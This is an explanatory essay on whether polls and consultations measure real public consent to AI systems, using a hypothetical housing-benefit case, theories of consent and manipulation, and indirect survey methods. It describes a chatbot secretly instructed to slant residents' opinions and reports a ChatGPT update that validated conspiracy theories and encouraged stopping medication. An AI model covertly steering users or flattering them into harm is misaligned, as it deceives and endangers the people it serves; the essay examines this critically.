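# Measuring genuine public consent when AI systems shape the opinions being measured

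## What a measure of public consent can get wrong

Public consent to an AI system is the agreement of the people who will live with that system's decisions. Nobody can observe it directly, so governments and companies estimate it from opinion polls, public consultations and online reactions, and cite the estimates as grounds for going ahead with the system. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of survey results in American and British government policy on AI and in the product plans of Anthropic and OpenAI.

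Besides sampling error, estimates of public consent can be wrong because some respondents are not real people, because real people hide what they think, or because AI systems helped form the opinions that people sincerely report. These problems can inflate opposition to an AI system as easily as support for it.

In a hypothetical case, a city wants an AI system to decide claims for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Officials currently read each claim themselves. The city commissions a poll and receives 1,000 responses, 620 for the change and 380 against. The council announces that the public has agreed.

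The announcement is true only if the 1,000 responses came from 1,000 residents who had an opinion about the plan, formed it in a way that leaves it their own, and said what they think. The published margin of error, about three percentage points either way for a sample of this size, reflects only chance in who ends up in the sample, so it doesn't cover any of these conditions.

### How a poll can arrive at 62% without consent

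The simplest failure is that some respondents are invented. A contractor who hopes to sell the system to the city runs software that completes the online poll 250 times, each time in favour. Removing those entries lowers support from 62% (620 of 1,000 responses) to 49% (370 of 750). Opponents of the plan could use the same software to produce a majority against it.

Real respondents may also hide their opinion. A woman who claims housing benefit tells the interviewer that she supports the plan because she suspects that the benefits office will see her answer. Her *stated opinion* is what she says when someone asks her directly or in public. Her *private opinion* is what she thinks, whether or not she would say it. *Preference falsification* means stating an opinion that differs from one's private opinion because of perceived social or political pressure. Her suspicion is enough, even if it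 is wrong. If 130 of the 620 supporters answered as she did, private support is 49%. Pressure can also make a poll understate support. On an estate where most neighbours campaign against the plan, some private supporters will tell an interviewer that they oppose it.

Covert influence is harder to detect because people's stated and private opinions may match. Suppose residents ask a city chatbot about rent and repairs, and officials have secretly instructed it to describe the plan more warmly than the alternatives. A tenant who has used the chatbot for months now supports the plan and says so freely. He would give the same answer on a more private questionnaire. To detect the influence, a researcher would need to know what he would have thought without the chatbot, and the closest available evidence is the opinions of similar residents who never used it. The secrecy matters in this example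 because open campaigning is an ordinary part of politics, though theories of legitimate influence disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

People can change their minds without hearing an argument. A resident who reads that 62% of the city backs the plan may conclude that so many neighbours are probably right. This is *sincere conformity*, a real change of private opinion caused by the belief that others hold the new view. Unlike preference falsification, it leaves no hidden opinion to recover. A well-designed question might reveal the old opinion of the woman who fears the benefits office, because she still holds it. Sincere conformity is not always a mistake, since other people's judgements can be good evidence. Whether the resident had good evidence depends largely on whether most of the city really backed the plan.

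Finally, some respondents have no settled view and answer anyway. A man who has never heard of the plan ticks "support" because it is the first box on the screen. He isn't under pressure or hiding his opinion, and next week he might tick the other box. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 respondents are like him and that 250 of them ticked "support". The city then has 370 settled supporters, 330 settled opponents and 300 undecided people. Supporters still outnumber opponents, but they are far from a majority of residents.

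*Manufactured consensus* is agreement that comes from invented voices, pressure or covert influence but is presented as independent judgement. The term fits the contractor's software and the secretly instructed chatbot, but not the case of the man who ticked the first box, because nobody set out to win his agreement. A poll can therefore give a false picture of public agreement even in a city where no one has tried to deceive anyone.

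### Why no single correction exists

The poll returns the same 62% in each version of the case, so the council cannot tell from the headline figure which version it is in. Each problem also needs a different remedy. A pollster can guard against invented respondents by checking that each response comes from a separate, real person. People who fear exposure need a question that conceals their individual answers even from the interviewer. The useful evidence of covert influence is a comparison between people who encountered it and people who did not. Respondents without a settled view need a "don't know" option, or information and time to think.

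A remedy for one failure can make another worse. If the city requires proof of identity, it shuts out the contractor's software but gives the frightened claimant more reason to think the benefits office will see her answer. Full anonymity reassures her but lets the software back in. Briefing residents before they answer helps the man who knew nothing about the plan, but gives whoever writes the briefing a new way to steer him.

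Errors can also cancel out, in which case correcting only some of them makes the estimate worse. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 responses are invented, all of them supportive, and that 38 of the 380 people who said they opposed the plan privately support it. Removing the invented responses leaves 520 supporters among 900 real people, or 58%. Adding the 38 hidden supporters brings the total to 558, or 62%. The original poll's 62% was right by accident, and an analyst who removed only the invented responses would have replaced it with a wrong figure. The council therefore has to find out which errors are present, and whether each one raises or lowers the estimate, before it adjusts anything.

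### Consent, approval, acquiescence and use

Even if 620 real residents gave frank and considered answers, the council would have a sound measure only of *approval*, a favourable judgement of the plan. *Consent* is a form of permission that people give when they know what they are agreeing to, they can refuse, and their refusal would make a difference.

Approval and consent do not always occur together. A homeowner with no claim of his own to submit may approve of the plan for other people's claims. A claimant may think it a poor plan and still consent to it because she accepts the result of a fair vote. *Acquiescence* is weaker than either, since it means only that a person does not resist. A tenant who ignores the consultation because she expects the council to go ahead regardless has acquiesced, and the council would be wrong to count her silence as agreement.

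*Use* is behaviour, and it may reveal very little about opinion. If the city closes its benefits counter and accepts claims only through the AI system, nearly every claimant will soon be using it, including those who told the pollster that they opposed it. The usage figures would mostly reflect how many people need help with their rent. Commercial products usually leave people more choice, but their use can still rise while approval falls. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that the chatbot reached that mark as public sentiment towards AI was getting worse. Some people may use a tool because their employer expects it, or because all their competitors have it, and still wish that it did not exist.

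The council may also need the consent of a particular group, which a figure for all residents doesn't measure. Suppose one resident in ten claims housing benefit and depends on the system to pay their rent. If 66% of other residents support the plan but only 26% of claimants do, the headline figure would still be 62%, even though claimants reject the plan by almost three to one. A poll of 1,000 would include only about 100 claimants, so its estimate of their support would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

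General surveys are also most likely to be wrong about small groups. Tahaei and colleagues cite British surveys of tobacco use that were presented as nationally representative. One put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%, but the surveys showed no such discrepancy for the majority population. A group's opinion of an unfamiliar computer system is unlikely to be easier to measure than a fact such as whether its members smoke.

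Whoever writes the questions also limits what people can agree to. The city's poll offered "support" and "oppose", so a resident who would accept the system only if an official reviewed every refusal had to choose an answer that didn't match her view. Participants could point out such gaps before a survey starts, but researchers seldom ask them. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI, and 38 lacked any feedback from participants at the design stage. Fourteen of the 44 claimed to have representative samples, though they used the word inconsistently.

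Even a well-made poll leaves the decision with whoever commissioned it. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation" ranks citizens' involvement in planning on eight rungs. Attitude surveys belong on the fourth, which Arnstein called consultation. Tahaei and colleagues conclude from the ladder that asking for people's opinions is a legitimate step but not enough on its own, and they point to Arnstein's preference for committees and partnerships in which citizens take part in the decision. They also warn of "participation washing", in which a show of public involvement gives a project credibility without giving the public any influence over it. One way to check the city's poll for this is to ask what the council would have done with a result of 38%. If it would have bought the system anyway, residents had no power to refuse, so their answers could not amount to consent, however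 honest they were.

### When AI is both the subject and the instrument

AI systems can help form people's opinions about AI and then help record them. OpenAI already has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that the largest category of ChatGPT use outside work is seeking information and clarification. Some of that information will be about AI.

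In the city, the loop could start when a resident asks a chatbot what the housing-benefit plan involves, then has it draft her comment for the consultation. The polling firm has too few young tenants in its sample, so it fills the gap with answers generated by a language model. Officials use another model to summarise several thousand comments. The council publishes its 62%, and the chatbot repeats that figure to the next resident who asks about the plan.

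Each stage has a counterpart outside the example. *AI Sovereignty and the Reshaping of Knowledge Production and Public Opinion* reports a 2025 roundtable at which opinion researchers described how algorithms that select content help set public priorities and give people personalised information. *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (2026) presents a method in which a language model reads social media accounts from the run-up to the 2020 US presidential election and extracts each owner's demographics and voting behaviour. The result resembles survey data, although no interviewer asks the account holders any questions.

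AI-generated answers are even further from the public. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article on the website of the US radio station AM 920 The Answer, describes them as a simulation of public opinion based on the model's training data. It warns that researchers may not notice a distortion until it has shaped policy. Weatherby and Recht, two critics of the practice quoted in Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, argue that such polls can "influence public opinion itself". A published majority such as the city's 62% might do this, because people can sincerely conform to it whether or not the respondents were human.

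*Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) traces the difficulty to the concept of public opinion, which has always had two meanings. It refers both to the beliefs that members of a political community hold and to the responses that researchers obtain with imperfect instruments whose results depend on context. Pollsters have long worked with the gap between the two. The paper argues that AI can blur the line between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. In the extreme case, where generated responses replace human ones, it predicts "epistemic collapse", in which opinion research loses its connection to the people it claims to represent. This argument assumes that nobody limits the substitution, and the paper also says that AI could enrich the study of public opinion, depending on the choices researchers make.

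Some of this circularity predates AI. Newspapers have reported on press laws and commissioned polls about them, and readers could still form their own opinions. A resident who learns about the housing-benefit plan from an accurate chatbot may well be better informed than her neighbours. The greater difficulty is that AI can make cross-checking less reliable. Suppose that the poll, the consultation and a simulated panel all put support near 62%. If the three were independent, their agreement would be strong evidence. But if one language model briefed the residents, drafted their comments and generated the panel, any slant in that model could push all three results the same way, and their agreement would add little to what the council could have learned from one of them.

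## When an influenced opinion counts as consent

Influence alone cannot cancel consent, or nobody could consent to anything. The tenant who came to support the housing-benefit plan after months of using a secretly instructed chatbot was influenced by others, but so was everyone else in the city. One neighbour relied on a council leaflet, another on her trade union, and a third on a brother who once waited eleven weeks for a payment. It is harder to say which influences do cancel consent, and whether the chatbot's is one of them.

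### Lippmann on the manufacture of consent

The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote about the "manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He considered it a very old art that had improved enormously because persuaders could now use psychological research and modern communications.

Lippmann started from the premise that a large public can directly do little more than say yes or no to a proposal that a small group has written. People usually say yes for different reasons, which the vote combines into a single result. In the city, one resident may want faster payments, another lower taxes, and a third an end to rude treatment at the benefits counter. The poll counts all three as supporters of the same contract, though none of them has read it.

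He also distrusted leaders who say they have merely uncovered a programme already in the public's mind. He wrote that if one could remove all suggestion from a crowd's experience, as in a laboratory, people would still have feelings, which would harden as people put them into words. But those feelings would not determine the choice of any particular policy. Anger about late payments could equally support the AI system or hiring twenty more officials, and the council decides which to offer as the answer.

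Lippmann thought some leadership was legitimate despite this. Wise leaders, he wrote, consult people partly "to make them feel that they have freely willed the result", and he accepted that some illusion in such consultations is unavoidable when the facts are complicated. He therefore explains how the council could produce its majority but gives no rule for when that majority counts as consent. His remark that every official is "in some degree a censor" does suggest checking whether the council withheld information from residents. The council knows how often the system made mistakes in trials, but residents know only what it chose to publish.

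### Acceptance that comes from power or lack of choice

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that a state which coerces people, and tells them they would be wrong to resist, owes them a justification. Coercive power can drill people into accepting its use, so their acceptance of the justification is not always evidence for it. Under Williams's *critical theory principle*, acceptance does not count if it was produced by the same coercive power that the justification is meant to support.

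The council has coercive power over claimants because it can stop the money that pays their rent. Suppose officials praise the AI system at every appointment and delay the cases of people who question it. After a year, many claimants sincerely believe the system is fair. Under Williams's principle, their acceptance still does not count.

The chatbot is a harder case because the council controls it, but a tenant who asks it about repairs is not under any threat. Williams thought the principle was sound but that it was difficult to decide what it means for power to have "produced" a belief. He also noted that the ability to justify something may be a power, though not merely the power to coerce. A council that wins residents over with good arguments can therefore rely on their agreement. The principle gives little protection against people who lack coercive power, such as the contractor who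 wants to sell the system or a campaign group that uses false stories to frighten residents into opposing it.

In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2022) argues that the critical theory principle is in tension with Williams's aim of deriving political standards from practices inherent in politics. This objection concerns the principle's foundations, so a council could still adopt the principle as a working rule.

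People's opinions can also adapt to their circumstances without anyone persuading them. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to ask why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if people tend to adjust those wants to what they can get. A utilitarian who adds up satisfied wants would conclude that the fox loses nothing when someone keeps it from the grapes, because it no longer wants them. Elster called wants that adjust in this way *adaptive preferences*. The fox's desires change through a blind mechanism that works, in Elster's phrase, "behind his back", unlike those of a Buddhist who deliberately trains himself to want less.

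A housing-benefit claimant might be in the fox's position. She once wanted an official to read her claim, but she has heard for years that the city cannot afford it. She now says she never cared who read it, and tells the pollster she supports the plan. Another claimant has knowingly compromised. She says she would still prefer an official but will accept the AI system as the best option on offer. A pollster could try to tell them apart by asking what they would choose if the city had money for both options. The test is imperfect, since someone who stopped wanting an official years ago may not start again as soon as a pollster mentions it.

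Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few theorists would ignore adaptive preferences altogether. Everyone fits some wishes to what is possible. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, David Enoch proposes a narrower test: a preference is not autonomous, meaning not fully the person's own, if an injustice played an appropriate role in causing it. Much depends on what counts as "appropriate". A man might oppose a new computer system because a faulty earlier one cut off his benefits. An injustice caused his opposition, but it also gave him good evidence. Enoch describes his political conclusions as very tentative.

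### Whether the person would stand by the view

For the American philosopher John Christman, autonomy depends on how a person reacts to the way her desire developed. Under the conditions he set out in 1991, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

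To apply Christman's account to the tenant, someone would have to show him the chatbot's secret instructions. If he says that he has since read the plan and still thinks it would get his rent paid sooner, that suggests the opinion is his own. If he says that he would never have trusted the chatbot's answers had he known who shaped them, that suggests it is not, even though his answer to the pollster was the same in both cases.

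Christman's 2009 revision of the test counts a view as the person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting, at length and in varied conditions, on how it arose. Feeling alienated means feeling constrained by the view and decidedly wanting to repudiate it. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that this leaves a wide grey area between rejecting a view and embracing it wholeheartedly. A tenant who is irritated by the secret instructions but shrugs them off would pass the test. The revised test also concerns a person's basic values and commitments, which seldom include an opinion about how housing benefit is administered.

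The influence may have shaped the reflection as well as the opinion. The tenant might ask the same chatbot whether he should mind what it did. If a second round of reflection is needed to check the first, it needs checking too, and so on without end. Christman describes this regress in *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The usual reply is to add conditions on the reflection, such as freedom from distorting influences, but that brings back the question of which influences distort.

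Even so, a pollster can ask a version of Christman's question by telling chatbot users about the instructions and asking for their opinion again. The pollster would need to interpret the results carefully, because a tenant who switches to opposition may be angry at the council for deceiving him without thinking any worse of the plan.

### What manipulation is

Whether an influenced opinion counts as consent may also depend on the persuader's methods. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of technology, define *manipulation* as hidden influence on a person's decision-making. Persuasion in the ordinary sense gives her reasons to weigh, and coercion removes her acceptable alternatives, but in both cases she normally knows what is happening. Manipulation bypasses her judgement because she can't allow for an influence she doesn't know about. A resident who sees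 the council's logo on a leaflet can guess why it praises the plan, but the tenant had no reason to suspect an answer about his boiler.

Klenk (2021) disputes this definition in *(Online) manipulation*. He argues that someone who openly guilt-trips another person is manipulating her, even though she can see it happening. The definition also makes manipulation depend on the victim. Under it, the council would not have manipulated the tenant if he had spotted the trick on his first day, even though the council would have done the same thing. Klenk fears that governments would then find it easier to train the public to notice tricks than to restrain the people who use them.

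Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without regard to whether it shows that person any reasons for it. Suppose the council announces that its chatbot promotes the plan, then tries forty versions of the wording and keeps the one that raises support most. If nobody asked whether that version told residents anything relevant, Klenk would call it manipulative despite the announcement. His definition also covers much ordinary selling, which he accepts because he does not think manipulation is always wrong.

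The hidden-influence definition is easier to use for judging a poll. An auditor can find out whether the council disclosed its instructions, but would need internal records to learn whether its staff cared about giving reasons. Requiring the influence to succeed also makes sense here, since instructions that changed nobody's mind would leave the 62% as it was, though they would still disgrace the council. Klenk's objection still shows that disclosure is not enough, because a resident can know exactly who is steering her and have no means of judging the plan.

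### When there was no earlier opinion

So far the tenant has had an opinion that the chatbot might have displaced, but survey research suggests that many people have no opinion to displace. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the American political scientist Philip Converse compared the same Americans' answers in 1956, 1958 and 1960 to questions such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The answers changed as if a minority held steady opinions while everyone else answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vaguely worded questions could produce much of this instability among people whose views were steady.

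John Zaller offered a less stark explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold a mixture of considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer an interviewer from whichever ones come to mind. A resident may support the plan on Monday after reading about a case of benefit fraud, and oppose it on Thursday after a friend describes a computer error. Both answers are sincere, and neither is a "real" opinion that the other distorts.

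If Zaller is right, it will often be impossible to measure how far the chatbot moved residents from their original opinions, because they had no settled opinions to begin with. Experiments can still measure a chatbot's effect, but not whether that effect was legitimate.

Constructivist political theorists hold that no public opinion exists, fully formed, before politics begins. Parties, campaigns and officials help to create the opinions and groups they claim to represent. Lisa Disch, in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), therefore argues against judging representatives by how well they follow preferences that citizens formed beforehand. She would judge the process by its *reflexivity*, roughly how far it allows people to contest what others claim on their behalf.

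Suppose two cities both report 62% support. The first published the system's trial results and sent the opponents' case to every household, while the second published nothing. A constructivist can distinguish between the two cities even if their residents hold the same views just as sincerely. They don't have to work out what anyone would have thought without the influence, which was the weak point of Christman's test and of any attempt to trace a belief to coercive power.

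An open process can still go wrong, since the better-funded side may dominate it or both sides may repeat the same false claim about error rates. Zaller's book offers a useful check, because he describes elites as dominating the public when they lead it to hold opinions it would not hold if it knew the best available information and analysis. Openness and knowledge therefore both matter, and a city could have either without the other.

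### The danger of paternalism

Each of these theories gives people a way to dismiss opinions they dislike. A campaigner against the plan can say that its supporters have adaptive preferences or fell for the chatbot. The council can just as easily say that opponents got their fears from a union leaflet or fake accounts. Once people believe such a charge, the side that made it can avoid answering the other's arguments.

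Quante warns that an over-demanding idea of autonomy leads to paternalism and supplies a justification for overriding a person's choices for her own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, because autonomy protects them from such interference. In the city, the risk falls mainly on claimants. They depend most on the council and have the fewest options, so theories about power and adaptation give the most grounds for discounting their opinions, although the system will affect them more than anyone else.

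Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 respondents used the secretly instructed chatbot and that 240 of them, or 80%, support the plan. Among the other 700, 380 support it, or 54%. If the two groups would otherwise have held similar views, about 163 of the chatbot users would have supported the plan anyway, and about 77 support it because of the chatbot. Nobody can tell which 77 they are, and an analyst who threw out all 240 would also discard the 163 whose support didn't depend on the chatbot. The groups may also have differed from the start, since people who like technology are more likely to use chatbots.

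Quante recommends treating people as autonomous by default until someone raises a specific challenge. In a poll, an opinion would then count unless there is evidence of a particular defect in how it was formed, such as a hidden instruction or a threat. The same standard of evidence should apply to supporters and opponents. A proven defect would mean that the poll had failed to establish consent, not that supporters should be counted as opponents. The council should then ask residents again under better conditions.

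### Four conditions that can be tested

The theories disagree about what makes an opinion a person's own, but together they suggest four conditions that an outsider can check without knowing people's private thoughts. The conditions concern how people came to agree and what they can do afterwards.

*Disclosure* means that people can find out who is trying to influence them and how. An auditor would compare the chatbot's instructions with what the council told users, and ask who paid for the campaigns on both sides. The council has to reveal any instruction that a reasonable user would not expect, such as one to favour the plan in answers about something else, but it doesn't have to explain the psychology behind every sentence in a leaflet.

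*Access to opposing arguments* is needed because a council could meet a disclosure requirement while publishing only good news about its plan. An auditor can ask the chatbot for the case against the plan and compare the answer with what opponents say. Pollsters can ask supporters to name the main objection to the plan, and opponents to name its main benefit. The aim is *informed support*, meaning support that remains after people have learned the main facts and the strongest opposing arguments. Citizens' panels and similar procedures can test for it directly. A council need not give every claim equal space or print a rumour it knows to be false.

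The *freedom to dissent* condition fails if opponents lose something by speaking, as the claimants in Williams's case did when officials delayed their payments. Records of delayed cases would help to show whether this happened. An auditor would also have to ask people what they fear. One claimant, for example, suspected that the benefits office would see her answer. The condition also protects people who privately support the plan while their estate campaigns against it.

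*The ability to withdraw* matters because people often agree to a policy before they feel its effects. Lippmann wrote in *Public Opinion* that when railway freight rates rise, whether consumers will pay the resulting prices does not depend on whether they nodded at the proposal nine months earlier. The city's residents agreed to a system that had not yet refused anyone's claim. If the council then signs a ten-year contract with no exit clause and dismisses the officials who used to read claims, a later change of mind can have no effect. An auditor can read the contract and check whether claimants may still ask for a human decision and whether the council has set a date to vote again.

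Withdrawing consent also requires a way for the council to learn that people have changed their minds. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people affected by an AI system should be able to report problems to a body that looks for patterns and acts on them. It cites an April 2025 ChatGPT update that made the chatbot validate conspiracy theories and encourage users to stop taking their medication. So many users complained online that OpenAI reversed the update after about a week. But Dai and colleagues note that social media favours problems that make popular posts and may miss failures that affect only a few people. If the city's system wrongly refused claims from tenants with irregular wages, most residents would never see it, and a repeat of the general poll might still return 62%.

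## Survey methods that let people hide their individual answer

Pollsters can use *indirect questions* to find out what people like the claimant who fears the benefits office privately think. These questions are designed to hide each respondent's opinion while still letting researchers estimate the group's average. The main forms are randomised response, the list experiment and the endorsement experiment.

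These methods all give noisier estimates than a direct question does, so a pollster needs some reason to think people are hiding something before using one.

### When people misreport

*Sensitivity bias* is the error in a survey estimate caused by some people not answering a sensitive question truthfully. If 62% of residents say they support the plan but only 52% privately do, the bias is 10 points.

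Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that sensitivity bias affects a respondent's answer only if four conditions all hold. She must have some person or organisation in mind as she answers, which they call a *social referent*. She must believe that this referent can learn her answer or nearly guess it, and that it prefers a particular answer. She must also expect that a different answer would have bad consequences for her or someone else, such as embarrassment, a fine or physical harm.

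The same question can be sensitive for one resident and harmless for another. The claimant meets all four conditions, with the benefits office as her referent. A homeowner may also suspect that officials read the answers, but he receives no payments that they could delay, so he can say what he likes.

These conditions concern what respondents believe, which the pollster may not be able to control. Afrobarometer, a survey network in Africa, ends its interviews by asking people who they think sent the interviewer. Blair, Coppock and Moor's supplementary materials show that the answers vary widely across individuals and countries, and that some people name the government.

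If the claimant is worried about the interviewer, or about a neighbour listening at the door, the pollster can have her answer on a tablet or by ballot box instead of asking an indirect question. This avoids the loss of statistical precision that indirect questions cause. But the survey firm may still be able to connect her answer to her name later, so this method would not reassure someone who fears the benefits office. With an indirect question, the firm's records normally don't contain her individual opinion.

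No kind of privacy helps people answer accurately if they have forgotten the truth or will not admit it to themselves. The theory also assumes that each respondent has a private opinion to misreport, but someone who ticked "support" because it was the first box on the screen does not have one.

### Randomised response

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Stanley Warner proposed using chance to protect respondents. In a version for the city, each resident draws a card that the interviewer cannot see. 70% of the cards say "I support the plan", and the other 30% say "I do not support the plan". The resident says only whether the statement on her card is true, so an answer of "true" could come from a supporter who drew the first statement or an opponent who drew the second.

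The pollster doesn't know who drew which card but does know the proportions in the pack. Let π be the share of residents who privately support the plan, p the chance of drawing the supportive statement, and λ the share who answer yes. Then

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π),

which rearranges to

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

Suppose 508 of 1,000 residents answer yes, so λ is 0.508. If p is 0.7, the estimated share of residents who privately support the plan is 0.208 divided by 0.4, or 52%.

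The cards add noise to this estimate. *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* (2017) gives its variance as λ(1 − λ) / [n(2p − 1)²], where n is the number of respondents. For the city, this gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if 1,000 people had answered a direct question honestly. The QuantEcon tutorial *Randomized Response Surveys* shows that the error shrinks as p rises. If p were 0.9, the city's standard error would be 2.0 points.

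A higher p also weakens the protection. An interviewer who knows that 52% of the city supports the plan would assume that any resident has a 52% chance of supporting it. After hearing a resident say yes, the interviewer could raise that estimate to 72% if p is 0.7, or to 91% if p is 0.9. If p were exactly 0.5, the interviewer could learn nothing from the answers about either the resident or the city as a whole.

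Other versions are easier to explain. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of governance researchers, describes a survey in Nigeria that asked people whether they had known any militants. Respondents threw a die out of the interviewer's sight. They said no if it showed 1, said yes if it showed 6, and told the truth otherwise. Chance alone makes a sixth of all answers "yes", so the researchers could estimate the true share by subtracting a sixth from the share of "yes" answers and dividing the remainder by two-thirds, the share of respondents who were answering truthfully.

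The *crosswise model* replaces the die with a harmless question, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in the first three months of the year. The pollster asks it alongside the sensitive question, and the respondent says only whether her two answers are the same or different. The algebra is the same as Warner's.

In *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015) found surprisingly few applications of a method that was then about fifty years old. One difficulty is that respondents have to follow unusual instructions and trust that these hide their answers. A claimant who opposes the plan may not want to say "yes" just because of a die roll.

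### List experiments

In a *list experiment*, people say how many items on a list apply to them, and a random half see one extra, sensitive item. The city's pollster might show one group four proposals: longer library hours, Sunday parking charges, a car-free high street, and the sale of the town hall. The other group sees the same four plus a proposal to let an AI system decide housing-benefit claims. Residents say how many proposals they support, but not which ones.

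Because the lists were assigned at random, the two groups should on average support the same number of the four ordinary proposals, so any difference between their averages comes from the fifth. If the group with the short list supports 1.90 proposals on average and the group with the long list supports 2.42, the difference is 0.52, which implies that 52% support the AI system. The figure in the direct poll was 62%, so a tenth of the city seems to be hiding its opposition.

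The council cannot tell from this result whether most residents support the plan. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation near 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for private support runs from about 43% to 61%.

The 10-point gap is even less certain, because the direct poll also has a standard error, about 1.5 points. Combining the two errors gives the gap a standard error of 4.7 points and an interval from roughly 1 to 19 points. This only just rules out the possibility that nobody is hiding anything, and nearly a fifth of residents could be overstating their support. With 500 people in each group instead of 1,000, the interval would include zero.

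Blair and colleagues traced where the noise comes from. When half of N respondents see each list, the variance of the estimate is

[π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1),

where V is the variance in how many ordinary items people choose and C is the covariance between that number and the sensitive answer. They took typical values from past experiments, 0.75 for V and 0.025 for C, and set π at 0.5. The terms in the bracket are then 0.25, 3.0 and 0.1, so about nine-tenths of the noise comes from opinions about such things as library hours. With 2,000 respondents the standard error is 4.1 points, against 1.1 for a direct question. In terms of variance the list experiment is about 14 times noisier, and a pollster would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

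A direct question may be consistently wrong by a few points, while a list experiment may be right on average but miss by more than that in any single survey. Blair and colleagues compared the two by root mean square error, which counts both kinds of error. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which slightly adjusts the published figures, reports that a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is preferable only when the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points.

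The list experiment was the better choice if the bias in the city is 10 points, but if it is 3 points, the direct poll would usually have come closer to the truth despite its bias. The pollster has to choose a method before knowing how large the bias is, so it helps to think first about whom respondents might fear.

Detecting a bias takes a larger survey than estimating support does. A survey of 1,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if the bias exceeds 16 points. Even with 2,000 people, the chance of detecting a 10-point bias is well below 80%.

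### Double lists and endorsement experiments

An ordinary list experiment is wasteful because half the respondents never see the sensitive item. In a *double list experiment*, everyone answers two lists of different ordinary items, and the pollster adds the sensitive item to one of them, chosen at random for each respondent. The pollster then calculates a difference for each list and averages the two. This roughly halves the variance, as doubling the sample would. In the city, it would reduce the standard error from 4.5 points to about 3.2.

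For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,500 people in July 2026 on Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. They asked 504 directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and used a double list to ask the other 1,996. Direct questioning gave a figure of 11.3% and the double list gave an estimate of 14.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

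Such close agreement might mean that people had little to hide, but a list and a direct question can also agree because both miss the same use. Sehgal and colleagues also examined the chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users on the platform and found that 68% had used it for help with a study. Part of the discrepancy may arise because these were different people from the survey respondents, only 63% of whom used ChatGPT weekly. The 408 also averaged more than 1,700 submissions each, which gave them many opportunities to use it. Forgetting may explain more of the discrepancy, since few of them had used ChatGPT on even 2% of their submissions.

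Pollsters can also use what they already know to reduce the number of respondents they need. One design asks the direct question first and uses the list experiment only for people who deny the sensitive view, which reduced the variance by 12% to 50% in the applications that Blair and colleagues cite. Another combined a list experiment on an anti-abortion measure with the known vote totals, which reduced the variance by 88%. A city that has not yet held a vote can't use this second design because it has no totals.

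In an *endorsement experiment*, the pollster asks residents to rate a local councillor on a five-point scale and never asks about the plan itself. A random half first read that she campaigned for the AI system. If that half rates her lower, the pollster infers that residents dislike the system. Researchers more often use the design in reverse. Respondents rate a policy, some after learning that a controversial group backs it, and the difference in ratings indicates what they think of the group.

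Endorsement experiments protect people better than lists do, because no answer exposes anyone's opinion of the plan. The results are harder to interpret, however. If the councillor's average rating falls by 0.3, researchers need a statistical model to estimate what percentage of residents oppose the plan. The model must assume that the plan itself caused the fall, but some residents might mark her down for campaigning about computers when the roads need repair. The estimates are also so noisy that researchers recommend asking about several people or policies.

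### How the methods fail

A list experiment depends on two assumptions besides random assignment. The first, *no design effects*, is that adding the sensitive item does not change people's answers about the other items. The second, *no liars*, is that people include the sensitive item in their count if and only if it applies to them.

An answer of "zero" or "five" reveals a respondent's view of all five proposals, including the AI system. A claimant who supports none of them may say "one" to hide her opposition to the system, which researchers call a *floor effect*. A *ceiling effect* occurs when someone who supports all five avoids saying "five". Pollsters reduce both risks by including one popular item, one unpopular item and two that the same person would rarely choose together. A survey in Mississippi, for example, paired paying union dues with giving money to the Tea Party, a conservative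 movement.

Careless answers cause a different error. Suppose a tenth of respondents pick a number at random. They will average 2 on a list of four items and 2.5 on a list of five, so the pollster will count half of them as supporters. In the city this would hardly matter, because true support is close to half. But if only 2% of people held some view, the same carelessness would raise the estimate to almost 7%.

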